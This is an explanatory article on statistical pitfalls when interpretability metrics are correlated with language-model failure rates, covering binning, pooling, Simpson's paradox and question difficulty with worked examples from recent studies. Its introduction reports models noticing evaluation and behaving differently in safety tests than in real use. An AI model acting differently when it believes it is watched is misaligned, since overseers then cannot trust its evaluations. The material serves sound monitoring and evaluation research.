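# Statistical pitfalls when internal metrics are correlated with model failure rates

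## Internal metrics, failure rates and the claims made about them

An internal metric is a number that researchers compute from a neural network's weights, from the values that pass through it while it processes an input, or from the provisional predictions it forms along the way. Papers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of neural networks, often report that such a metric correlates with how often a model fails, for example by giving a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, writing a harmful reply or misreading a photograph. The metric could help a developer catch risky outputs or choose between models, and it might point to the cause of the errors. Its usefulness depends on what the data points behind the correlation represent and how the researchers produced them.

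Internal metrics are in demand partly because watching behaviour alone is becoming less useful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six had lower success rates in the tests.

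### What researchers measure inside a model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, usually several thousand long, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list and adds something to it. This running list is called the residual stream, and the numbers at any point in the model are called its activations. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, so a 500-token reply produces 40,000 lists to choose from, one for each token at each layer.

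A matrix converts the last layer's output into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can apply the same matrix to an earlier layer's output to get an intermediate prediction. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses these predictions to define the deep-thinking ratio, which is the share of tokens whose intermediate predictions settle only in the late layers.

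A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on activations to predict a label. It is usually linear, meaning that its score is a weighted sum of the activations. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations from the end of the question, before the model began its answer. Because the weights are fitted to examples with known outcomes, a probe can only be tested on examples that weren't used to train it.

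A direction is a vector in the same space as the activations. Projecting activations onto a direction of length one means taking the dot product of the two, which gives a single score. In two dimensions, the activations (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) give 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. A common way to get a direction is to subtract one set of mean activations from another. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) took a model's mean activations from when it answered in its default assistant role and subtracted its mean activations from when it played other characters, such as a bard or a ghost.

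Many researchers suppose that directions correspond to features, meaning properties of the text such as its language or topic. On this view, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them share directions, which is known as superposition. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. The strength of any entry can then serve as an internal metric. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did not use sparse autoencoders because these require extra assumptions. Instead, they used the angles between a model's representations of single concepts to predict which combinations of concepts the model would get wrong.

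Some metrics describe the shape of many activation vectors at once. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov et al., 2026) treats an image classifier's activations for images of one class as a cloud of points and measures, among other things, the cloud's effective dimension.

### Failure rates and who grades them

A failure rate is the share of responses, in a stated set, that count as failures under a stated grading rule. Changing the set can change the rate greatly. In the Assistant Axis study, Lu and colleagues put harmful questions to three models and got harmful replies between 0.5% and 4.5% of the time. When a prompt first told the models to play a character likely to comply, the range was 65.3% to 88.5%. Changing the grading rule has a smaller effect. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model that Lugoloobi and colleagues tested,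 failed on 27.6% of problems when graded on its one deterministic answer, and on 23.7% when graded on the majority answer from five samples.

Models usually draw each token partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Its failure rate on a question is therefore an estimate from a sample of answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question from their smaller models but only 5 from the larger, more expensive GPT-OSS-20B. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5) = 0.22 with 5 answers and 0.07 with 50.

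For mathematics, a program can extract the final answer and compare it with the answer key. For harmfulness or sycophancy, the grader is usually another language model, which researchers check against a person on a sample. The judge model in the Assistant Axis study agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 replies. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studied capitulation, in which a model drops a correct answer because the user objects. Its judge matched a human on 81% of 200 exchanges. If the judge and the human had each assigned labels at random, at the same rates as before, they would have agreed on about 35%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.81 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or 0.71. The study counts a switch to a wrong answer as a failure but leaves out cases in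 which the model only withdraws its answer. Another team could reasonably count those too, and would then be correlating the internal metric with a different failure rate.

### Correlation in a small example

Suppose a model answers six questions, ten times each. For each question, the researchers record a metric, the failure rate over the ten answers, and the outcome of one more answer.

| Question | A | B | C | D | E | F |
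|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Failure rate | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| One further answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. With x for the metric, y for the failure rate and bars for their means, the formula is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

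Here that gives 2.3 / √(17.5 × 0.40) = 0.87, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. Spearman correlation, which is 0.89 here, applies the same formula to ranks, so it depends only on the order of the values. If the model had failed question F every time, Spearman would still be 0.89, but Pearson would fall to 0.84 because the last point would be further from the line.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits outcomes that are either right or wrong. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5. The last row of the table has two failures, F and C, and four successes, which make eight failure-success pairs. F scores higher than all four successes and C scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 6/8, or 0.75.

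A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the metric and the failures were unrelated. The six failure rates can be assigned to the six questions in 720 ways, and 16 of them give a Pearson correlation of 0.87 or more in either direction, so p = 16/720, or about 0.02. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The standard approximation for a correlation gives 0.20 to 0.99 here, which is consistent with anything from a weak relation to a nearly perfect one. The same correlation from 48 questions would give an interval of 0.78 to 0.92.

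Both calculations assume independent data points. If the six questions were two problems, each worded three ways, the formulas would give the same interval and p-value, but the interval would be too narrow and the p-value too small.

A confounder is a variable that influences both the metric and the failure rate, making them correlate. Suppose A, B and C take one step to solve, while D, E and F take several. The mean metric rises from 2 in the first group to 5 in the second, and the mean failure rate rises from 0.13 to 0.47. If extra steps raise both, they account for some of the 0.87 correlation, perhaps all of it. Counting steps would also have taken less work than measuring the model's internals.

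### From prompts to a claim

In a study of this kind, researchers first choose a set of prompts, which limits the range of subjects and difficulty their results apply to. They sample the model's responses at some randomness setting and grade them. They then compute the metric by picking a layer, picking tokens (such as the last one of the prompt or all those of the reply) and reducing the values there to one number. They average, pool or group these numbers so that each data point has one metric value and one outcome. Finally, they calculate the correlation between the two and use it to argue for a claim.

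The way researchers aggregate their data determines the unit of analysis, or what one data point represents. If a model answers 200 questions 10 times each, at 500 tokens per response, they have a million token activations per layer, 2,000 graded responses, 200 questions and one model. They can correlate the metric with failure across the 2,000 responses, across 200 question averages, or across 5 averages after sorting the responses into bins by metric. The coefficients can differ widely even though the experiment is the same, because averaging removes some kinds of variation and keeps others. In a comparison between models, the whole experiment provides only one data point.

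### Three claims that rest on one correlation

A paper may use a correlation to argue that a metric ranks one model's responses by risk. A monitor that holds back the most suspicious 1% of replies depends on such a ranking. Testing this claim requires many responses from that model, each with its own grade and metric value, and preferably several responses to the same question, some of them failures and some not. Comparing responses to the same question holds difficulty fixed. Otherwise, a metric can do well merely by separating hard questions from easy ones. A question-only baseline, which predicts failure without seeing the response or the activations, shows how well a metric could do through that separation alone. A metric read at the end of a prompt has the same value for every response to that prompt, so it can rank prompts but not the responses to a single prompt.

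Someone choosing which model to deploy needs the metric to rank models. Each model is then one data point, and adding prompts makes each point more precise but doesn't add more points. The models must be tested on the same prompts and graded by the same rule, and they should be independent. Ten versions of one base model (a model family) provide less information than ten models with separate origins.

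A metric that ranks responses well within each model can still rank models wrongly. For example, if every failure scores 8 and every success 6 in model P, while every failure scores 3 and every success 1 in model Q, the AUROC within each model is a perfect 1. But if P fails 10% of the time and Q 60%, P's average score is 6.2 and Q's is 2.2, so a buyer who chose the model with the lower average score would pick the worse one. A metric that depends only on a model's weights might rank models well, but it cannot single out a bad response because it has the same value for every response from that model.

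The strongest claim is that the metric explains why the model fails. Observational data alone cannot establish this, however many data points there are, because the same correlation can appear whether the internal quantity causes the failures or a third factor causes both. Researchers have to change the quantity inside the model, leave the rest of the computation as it was, and see whether the failure rate changes. They also need a control, such as an equally large change along an unrelated direction, because any large enough disturbance will alter the model's behavior.

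Recent studies differ in both their metrics and their units of analysis. In the table below, an episode is one exchange in which the model answers, the user objects and the model answers again. Effective utility, a companion measure to effective dimension, falls when a network compresses its classes too far. Some of the statistics relate the metric to success, and others relate it to failure.

| Study | Internal metric | Failure | Unit of analysis | Number of units | Statistic |
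|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Projection of a conversation's first turn on the Assistant Axis | Harmful replies to 440 follow-up questions | First turn (a role plus a question) | 2,750 | r = 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Chen and colleagues | Deep-thinking ratio | Wrong answers in mathematics and science | Bin of responses | 5 per model and benchmark | Pearson r with accuracy, 0.687 on average |
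| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Linear probe at the end of the prompt | Wrong answers among those sampled | Question | Held-out part of about 4,000 | Spearman with success rate, 0.40 to 0.64 |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | Projection on a capitulation direction | Correct answer replaced by a wrong one | Episode, within questions that had both outcomes | Episodes from a pool of 568 questions | AUROC 0.778 in one 7-billion-parameter model |
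| Chou and colleagues, training experiment | Effective dimension of class clouds | Low accuracy on new image classes | Trained network | Up to 48 per architecture and optimizer | Pearson r, one per setting |
| Chou and colleagues, pretrained models | Effective dimension and utility | Lower accuracy than the same architecture with other weights | Pair of weight sets on one dataset | 126 | 92 correct predictions (73%) |

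## What averaging, binning and pooling do to a correlation

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) gives the classic example of how averaging changes a correlation. In the 1930 United States census, 16.3% of Black people and 2.7% of white people aged ten and over were illiterate, and the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. Across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate was 0.773. Across the Census Bureau's nine regional divisions, it was 0.946.

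The correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate even changed sign. Among individuals it was 0.118, with about 9.9% of foreign-born people illiterate against 3.1% of people born in the United States. It was −0.526 across states and −0.619 across the nine divisions, because immigrants were concentrated in parts of the country where illiteracy was low overall.

Robinson called a correlation between group averages or percentages an ecological correlation. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that such a correlation also holds for individuals. According to Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, the psychologist E. L. Thorndike had made the same argument in 1939, and the term "ecological fallacy" seems to date from a 1958 paper by the sociologist Hanan Selvin.

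Group correlations tend to be larger than individual ones because averaging cancels many individual differences that have nothing to do with either variable. They can have a different sign because groups also differ in other ways, such as the quality of their schools. We can't tell from group percentages which of these has happened. In a town of 100 people where 20 are foreign-born and 10 are illiterate, the number who are both could be anything from 0 to 10, so the correlation across individuals could be anything from −0.17 to 0.67. Similarly, we can't tell from a topic's average metric and failure rate whether the responses with high metric values were the ones that failed.

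### A weak relation sorted into five bins

Researchers often present an internal metric by sorting responses by the metric, dividing them into bins of equal size and plotting each bin's accuracy. Suppose a model answers 30 questions 25 times each, giving 750 responses. Each response has a metric value x drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and its probability of being correct is 0.5 + 0.05x. To keep the example simple, all questions are equally difficult.

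The metric has a standard deviation of 1. Half the responses are correct, so the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5. The covariance between the two is 0.05, which makes the correlation across responses 0.05 / (1 × 0.5) = 0.10. The metric therefore accounts for 1% of the variance in outcomes. Its AUROC for picking out correct responses is 0.56.

Sorting the responses into five bins of 150 gives these averages:

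| Bin | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of x | −1.40 | −0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 1.40 |
| Expected accuracy | 43.0% | 47.3% | 50.0% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The five expected accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.047. The observed accuracy in each bin also has a standard error of √(0.25 / 150) = 0.041. The correlation between bin means is therefore about 0.047 / √(0.047² + 0.041²) = 0.75. Binning has averaged out most of the noise without changing the relation between the metric and the outcome.

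A correlation of 0.75 from five points is weak evidence. The usual test converts r into t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²). Five points give three degrees of freedom, and t must exceed 3.182 in absolute value for p to fall below 0.05. Solving for r gives 3.182 / √(3.182² + 3) = 0.878, so any correlation between −0.878 and 0.878 is not significant at the 0.05 level. The approximate 95% confidence interval around 0.75 runs from −0.39 to 0.98.

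The number of bins is the researcher's choice, and it changes the result a great deal:

| Data points | Responses in each | Expected correlation | Size needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 15 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 75 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Binning raises the correlation coefficient but weakens the test. A test on the 750 responses would detect the relation in about 78% of repetitions of this study, compared with about 43% for a test on the five bins. With ten times as many responses, the binned correlation would rise to about 0.97, while the correlation across responses would still be 0.10.

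Binning by the metric preserves the slope. Accuracy rises by 14 percentage points between the lowest and highest bins, whose means are 2.8 standard deviations apart, which gives the original slope of 5 points per standard deviation. Apart from noise, binning by the metric also doesn't reverse the sign, whereas census divisions can because they group people by where they live. A binned plot therefore shows the shape and size of a relation well, but its correlation coefficient mostly reflects how many responses are in each bin.

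In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu and colleagues reported correlations across single questions and across bins for the same data. They gave three models questions that chain two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and kept only those for which the model knew both facts separately. Their metric, compositional interference, is higher when the model's representations of the two parts point in similar directions. Across single questions, its correlation with a correct answer was −0.210 for Llama-3.2-3B, −0.146 for OLMo-7B and −0.207 for Qwen2.5-14B. Across bins, the coefficients were 0.885, 0.902 and 0.914, which are positive because the bins run from high interference to low. OLMo had the weakest correlation across single questions, but its binned coefficient was higher than Llama's. Interference accounts for about 2% of the variance in OLMo's answers and 81% of the variance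 in its bin averages.

### The deep-thinking ratio

The deep-thinking ratio is a metric whose main evidence is a set of five-bin correlations. To compute it, Chen and colleagues take the model's intermediate prediction at every layer, for every token of a response. They compare each intermediate prediction p with the final prediction q using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

D = H((p + q) / 2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

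where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 when the two predictions are identical. A token settles at the first layer where D is 0.5 or less. If that layer is in the last part of the network, starting at 85% of its depth, the token is a deep-thinking token. In a model with 36 layers, this means layer 31 or later. The ratio is the share of such tokens in the response. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B answered the same competition problem twice. The wrong answer was 27,724 tokens long and had a ratio of 13.9%, while the correct one was 3,725 tokens long and had a ratio of 19.0%.

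The study covered eight model variants. Six were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each at low, medium and high reasoning levels, and the other two were DeepSeek-R1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Each variant answered every question 25 times on four benchmarks: AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition for school students), HMMT 2025 (another mathematics competition) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). For each of the 32 combinations of variant and benchmark, Chen and colleagues sorted the responses into five bins by their ratio and computed the Pearson correlation between the ratio and accuracy.

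The average correlation was 0.687. The next best measures were self-certainty (0.605), which is higher when the model's predictions are more concentrated, and a preference for shorter responses (0.594). Two of the 32 correlations were negative, both on AIME 2024: −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Twelve of the 32 exceed 0.878, the threshold for a single set of five points. The published figures are averages over 30 random seeds, so they are steadier than a single five-point correlation, but every seed uses the same questions. The agreement in sign across 30 combinations is better evidence for the metric than the size of any one coefficient, even though the combinations share questions and, in some cases, model weights.

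An AIME edition has 30 questions, so with 25 responses per question, the bins are the same size as in the example above. A correlation as weak as 0.10 across single responses would be enough to produce a typical result from this study. Chen and colleagues don't report that correlation, so its actual strength is unknown.

Bin size may also explain some of the differences between benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so its bins hold 990 responses instead of 150. In the example, bins of that size would raise the correlation from 0.75 to 0.95. The deep-thinking ratio has its highest average correlation on GPQA-Diamond, at 0.87, compared with 0.45 to 0.74 on the other three. The thresholds may also contribute, because Chen and colleagues chose 0.5 and 85% partly for their high correlations on GPQA-Diamond, using GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning. But the average log probability of a response's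 tokens has no thresholds to tune, and its correlation is also highest on GPQA-Diamond, at 0.78 compared with 0.32 to 0.62 elsewhere. Larger bins could help explain why both metrics have their highest correlations there.

The correlation can also depend on the choice of divergence. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the related Kullback–Leibler divergence, the correlation for GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning on AIME 2025 went from 0.869 to −0.698. They attribute this to numerical instability in the Kullback–Leibler version.

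Each bin also mixes responses to different questions, so the ratio may only be separating hard questions from easy ones.

The best reply to this objection is a second experiment, which selects among responses to the same question. The method, called Think@n, starts 48 responses and uses the deep-thinking ratio of the first 50 tokens to choose which 24 to finish. The final answer is the most common one among those 24. The table compares this method with a majority vote over all 48 responses and with a vote over the 24 with the highest self-certainty.

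| Model and benchmark | Vote over all 48 | Top 24 by self-certainty | Top 24 by deep-thinking ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 87.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 93.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 80.0% | 78.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 73.8% | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
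| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPQA-Diamond | 67.8% | 68.2% | 69.7% |

Think@n matched or beat the full vote in all eight comparisons with about half the compute, and it beat self-certainty in seven, which is evidence that the ratio carries some information within a question. The effect looks small, though. The largest gain over the full vote is 3.4 percentage points, and a single AIME question is worth 3.3. Chen and colleagues also report two scores for GPT-OSS-120B's full vote on AIME 2025, 92.7% in the table and 90.0% in a separate comparison. That difference of 2.7 points is larger than the 2.0-point gain in the table. A vote over 24 randomly chosen responses would have been a useful control, because it would also halve the compute and might lose little accuracy.

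### The Assistant Axis and averages over 440 questions

The Assistant Axis study by Lu and colleagues averages only the outcome. The researchers combined 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions to create 2,750 opening turns, and projected each model's mean activations during its answers onto the Assistant Axis. They then continued each conversation with 440 harmful questions, one at a time, and calculated the share of harmful replies. Opening turns further from the default assistant tended to have a higher share of harmful replies, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 across the three models.

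This is a correlation with a rate. All 440 replies that follow an opening turn share one metric value, so the metric can't rank them. The correlation across single replies must be smaller, because the covariance stays the same but single replies vary more than rates do. It shrinks by the ratio of the two standard deviations. For example, if the average harmful rate were 10% and the rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, single replies would have a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. The correlation would then be a third as large, or 0.13 to 0.17.

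The 2,750 opening turns are not independent either, because every role appears ten times and the role affects the harmful rate. Lu and colleagues give the example of an angel and a demon, which are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful replies. A correlation of 0.45 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.48 with 2,750 independent turns, and 0.35 to 0.54 with 275 independent roles. Both intervals exclude zero, but the wider one better reflects the uncertainty.

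Lu and colleagues found that opening turns near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful replies. Conversations far from that end are riskier on average, but many of the characters found there are harmless. The result is therefore more useful to a developer for identifying low-risk conversations than for identifying harmful ones.

### Between-group and within-group correlation

Pooling means analysing data from several groups together as if they were one group. The groups might be questions, subjects, languages or models. The pooled correlation combines two relations: one between the group averages, and another among cases in the same group. The formula is

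r = ηₓ ηᵧ r_B + √(1 − ηₓ²) √(1 − ηᵧ²) r_W

Here, r_B is the correlation between group means, weighted by group size, and r_W is the correlation between values after subtracting each value's group mean. ηₓ² is the share of the metric's variance that lies between groups, and ηᵧ² is the same share for the outcome. Robinson published this equation solved for r_B and used it to explain why the correlation was higher across the nine divisions than across the 48 states. Merging areas makes the groups more alike, which lowers ηₓ and ηᵧ, so r_B generally has to rise to compensate.

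The formula also accounts for the five bins. About 90% of the metric's variance lies between bins, so ηₓ is 0.947, but less than 2% of the outcome variance does, so ηᵧ is 0.125. r_B is 0.757 before rounding, so the between-bin term is 0.947 × 0.125 × 0.757 = 0.090. The within-bin term adds the remaining 0.010, for a total of 0.10.

When the two terms have opposite signs, the pooled correlation can have the wrong sign. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. In the following made-up example, a model answers 100 arithmetic questions and 100 chemistry questions, and each response has either a low or a high value of some metric.

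| | Failures, low metric | Failures, high metric |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Chemistry | 48 of 80 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Both subjects | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

Within each subject, responses with a high value fail 10 percentage points more often. In the combined data they fail 20 points less often, because most of the high values come from arithmetic, the easier subject. The pooled correlation of −0.204 is the sum of a between-subject term, 0.60 × 0.449 × (−1) = −0.269, and a within-subject term, 0.80 × 0.894 × 0.091 = 0.065. A monitor that used the pooled result would hold back responses with low values, which fail less often in both subjects.

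The deep-thinking ratio also reverses across reasoning levels. Within a level, responses with a higher ratio tend to be more accurate. But when Chen and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning level, which changes only an instruction in the prompt, its average ratio fell and its accuracy rose. They suggest that the model spreads its work over more tokens at high levels, so each token needs less late revision. They also warn that the ratio may not be comparable between models or modes. A developer who chose the reasoning level with the highest ratio would pick the least accurate one.

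Lu and colleagues encountered Simpson's paradox in their two-fact questions. The model's activations cluster by type of prompt and task, and the clusters differ in both typical interference and accuracy. Before the researchers corrected for this, the correlation between interference and correct answers was +0.178, even though interference went with errors within individual clusters. After they subtracted each cluster's mean from its activations, the correlation became −0.210. Because this correction changed the sign of the result, other researchers would need to know exactly how to repeat it. Lu and colleagues identified the clusters by looking at plots for the Llama model and used an algorithm for the other two models.

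### Pooling across languages

Language is an obvious source of group differences, since models are trained on far more text in some languages than in others. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, used 9,000 test items across 15 African languages. For each item, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ogunade tested whether internal metrics could identify the items worth passing from a small model to a larger one, so the outcome was the increase in the probability of the right answer when the larger model took over, which is related to failure but is not a failure rate.

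Pooling data across languages can inflate a metric's correlation with the outcome or hide it. Angular dispersion measures how widely the directions of an item's token vectors spread. In layer 8 of the mDeBERTa model, 76% of its variance lay between languages, and its correlation with the outcome was +0.296 in the pooled data but only +0.061 within languages. Effective rank estimates how many dimensions the token vectors occupy. In layer 12, only 4% of its variance lay between languages, and its correlation was −0.009 in the pooled data but −0.127 within languages, with the same sign in 12 of the 15. A researcher who screened metrics by pooled correlation would have kept angular dispersion and dropped effective rank, although effective rank had the stronger relation within languages. These are all rank correlations that control for the small model's confidence, the number of tokens and how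 finely the text splits into tokens.

Ogunade then tested whether the between-language share of a metric's variance could predict how much pooling would distort its correlation. Across 27 combinations of metric, layer and model, the rank correlation was 0.415 (p = 0.032). But the bootstrap confidence interval ran from −0.031 to 0.737, and nearly all of the relation came from one of the three models, so Ogunade dropped the claim. Under the formula above, large differences in a metric between languages distort the pooled correlation only if the outcome also differs between languages and the two sets of averages are related, so there is little reason to expect a simple rule.

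The within-language correlation with effective rank was also too weak to be useful in practice. At −0.127, it accounts for less than 2% of the variance in ranks. None of the methods Ogunade tried for choosing which items to send to the larger model was as accurate as sending them all.

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, pooling partly hid a relation between interference and factual recall. Lu and colleagues tested ten languages and analysed each separately. Across single facts in Llama-3.2-3B, interference correlated negatively with correct answers in all ten, from −0.288 in Dutch to −0.081 in Chinese. They also grouped the facts into 20 topics per language, such as national capitals, and compared each topic's average accuracy with its interference. The rank correlations ranged from −0.68 in Ukrainian to +0.11 in Vietnamese, and five of the ten had p-values below 0.05. When the researchers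 pooled all the language-topic combinations, the relation was only weakly negative, because differences between languages partly masked it.

### Multilevel models and resampling by question

The simplest way to remove group differences is to calculate the correlation within each group and average the results. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) used this method to study whether a model's longer responses are more or less predictable per token. The study sampled 100 responses to each of 100 prompts per task and calculated a correlation for each prompt. On coding tasks, the average correlation between length and uncertainty per token was −0.41 for the base version of Qwen3-8B and +0.61 for the version trained to follow instructions. Differences between prompts can't have produced either figure. But the method needs many responses per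 prompt, and it has to leave out every prompt that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, because the outcome doesn't vary.

A multilevel model can use all the data at once. It is a regression that gives each group its own baseline. For response i to question j, a suitable version is

log-odds of failure = α + β_W (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ) + β_B x̄ⱼ + uⱼ

where x̄ⱼ is the question's average metric value. The coefficient β_W describes how failure changes with the metric among responses to the same question, and β_B describes how it changes between questions. The term uⱼ is the question's own baseline, or random intercept, which the model treats as a draw from a normal distribution. Questions with few responses borrow information from the others through that distribution. If the effect of the metric itself might vary from question to question, the researcher can let β_W vary too.

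Including the question's average is important because a random-intercept regression with only the raw metric xᵢⱼ has one coefficient for the relations within and between questions, so it estimates a mixture of the two. Cheng and colleagues used random intercepts for prompts and model families in a regression of how much a model's responses differ in meaning. They had only three families, which is very few for estimating how much families vary.

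Even with the right coefficient, a calculation that treats every response as independent will understate the uncertainty. The earlier example had 30 questions with 25 responses each and a correlation of 0.10. If the questions instead differ in difficulty, with success rates that have a standard deviation of 0.3 around an average of 50%, then 0.3² / 0.25 = 36% of the variance in outcomes lies between questions. If half of the metric's variance also lies between questions, a standard approximation divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.36 × 0.5 = 5.3. The 750 responses are then equivalent to about 141 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval widens from [0.03, 0.17] to [−0.07, 0.26].

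A clustered bootstrap gives such an interval without requiring the researcher to estimate these shares. The researcher draws 30 questions at random from the original 30, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all 25 responses to each question drawn. The researcher then recalculates the correlation, repeats the process a few thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This range shows how the correlation might change with new questions, which is usually what readers want to know. An ordinary bootstrap draws single responses, so it shows how the correlation might change with new responses to the same questions. With fewer than about ten groups, neither the clustered bootstrap nor a multilevel model gives a dependable interval.

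Ogunade calculated the interval both ways when comparing two models' accuracy in the 15 languages. The smaller model was more accurate by 2.2 percentage points. Drawing single items gave a 95% interval of 0.9 to 3.5 points, which suggests a real difference. Drawing languages first, and then items within them, gave an interval of −3.5 to 8.3 points. Each model was better in about half the languages, often by more than ten points, so another set of languages could easily have favored the larger model.

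### When the aggregate is the right quantity

Robinson's result led many researchers to distrust group data in general. An article from Harvard Medical School on a later reanalysis of the census figures calls this an overinterpretation, since Robinson had shown only that group data can't reveal the characteristics of individuals. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes the opposite error of assuming that associations between individuals are always closer to the true causes. Some causes act on whole groups. Everyone in a city breathes similar air, for example, so comparing cities may reveal more about the effects of pollution than comparing neighbors.

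An aggregate correlation is the right one when someone will use the metric to make decisions about aggregates. A company that wants to know which characters its chatbot can safely play needs to predict the rate of harmful responses for each character, and the Assistant Axis study measures almost that. If a developer with a limited translation budget wants to know which topics a model handles worst in Russian, the correlation across topics matters more than the one across single facts. Averaging also helps when the metric is noisy for a single response but steady over many, as long as the developer can average as many responses when using it.

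The study should then use the same groups that the decision is about. A developer can choose between characters, topics or languages, which exist independently of the analysis. Few decisions depend on quintiles of a metric, because these exist only after someone has sorted a particular set of responses.

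## Question difficulty as a hidden common cause

When the groups in a pooled analysis are questions, they differ most obviously in difficulty. Hard questions produce different activations from easy ones, and models are more likely to answer them wrongly. Any metric that rises with difficulty will therefore correlate with failure, even if it doesn't differ between right and wrong responses to the same question. Someone could make similar predictions from the questions alone.

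### Same-question and different-question pairs

AUROC compares every failed response with every successful one, counting ties as half. In some of these pairs both responses answer the same question, and in the rest they answer different questions. The overall AUROC is a weighted average of the results for these two groups:

AUROC_pooled = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between

Here λ is the share of pairs that come from the same question. If question q has f_q failures and s_q successes, then

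λ = Σ f_q s_q / (Σ f_q × Σ s_q)

Bulut (2026) draws two conclusions from this formula in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. First, a score that depends only on the question is the same for every response to it, so all same-question pairs tie and the within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5, however well the score predicts difficulty. Second, a study with only one response per question has no same-question pairs, because f_q or s_q is 0 for every question, so λ is 0. In such a study, even a pooled AUROC of 0.95 can't show by itself that the metric separates good responses to a question from bad ones.

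Suppose a model attempts 100 questions ten times each. It solves half of them nine times out of ten and the other half once out of ten. A score gives 1 to every response to a hard question and 0 to every response to an easy one. There are 500 failures and 500 successes, which make 250,000 pairs:

| Failure on | Success on | Pairs | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question | Easy question | 450 × 450 = 202,500 | Failure |
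| Hard question | Hard question | 450 × 50 = 22,500 | Tie |
| Easy question | Easy question | 50 × 450 = 22,500 | Tie |
| Easy question | Hard question | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | Success |

The pooled AUROC is (202,500 + 45,000 / 2) / 250,000 = 0.90. Each question contributes 9 × 1 = 9 same-question pairs, for a total of 900, or 0.36% of all pairs. If the score also ranked the responses to each question perfectly, with comparisons between questions unchanged, the pooled AUROC would rise only to 0.902.

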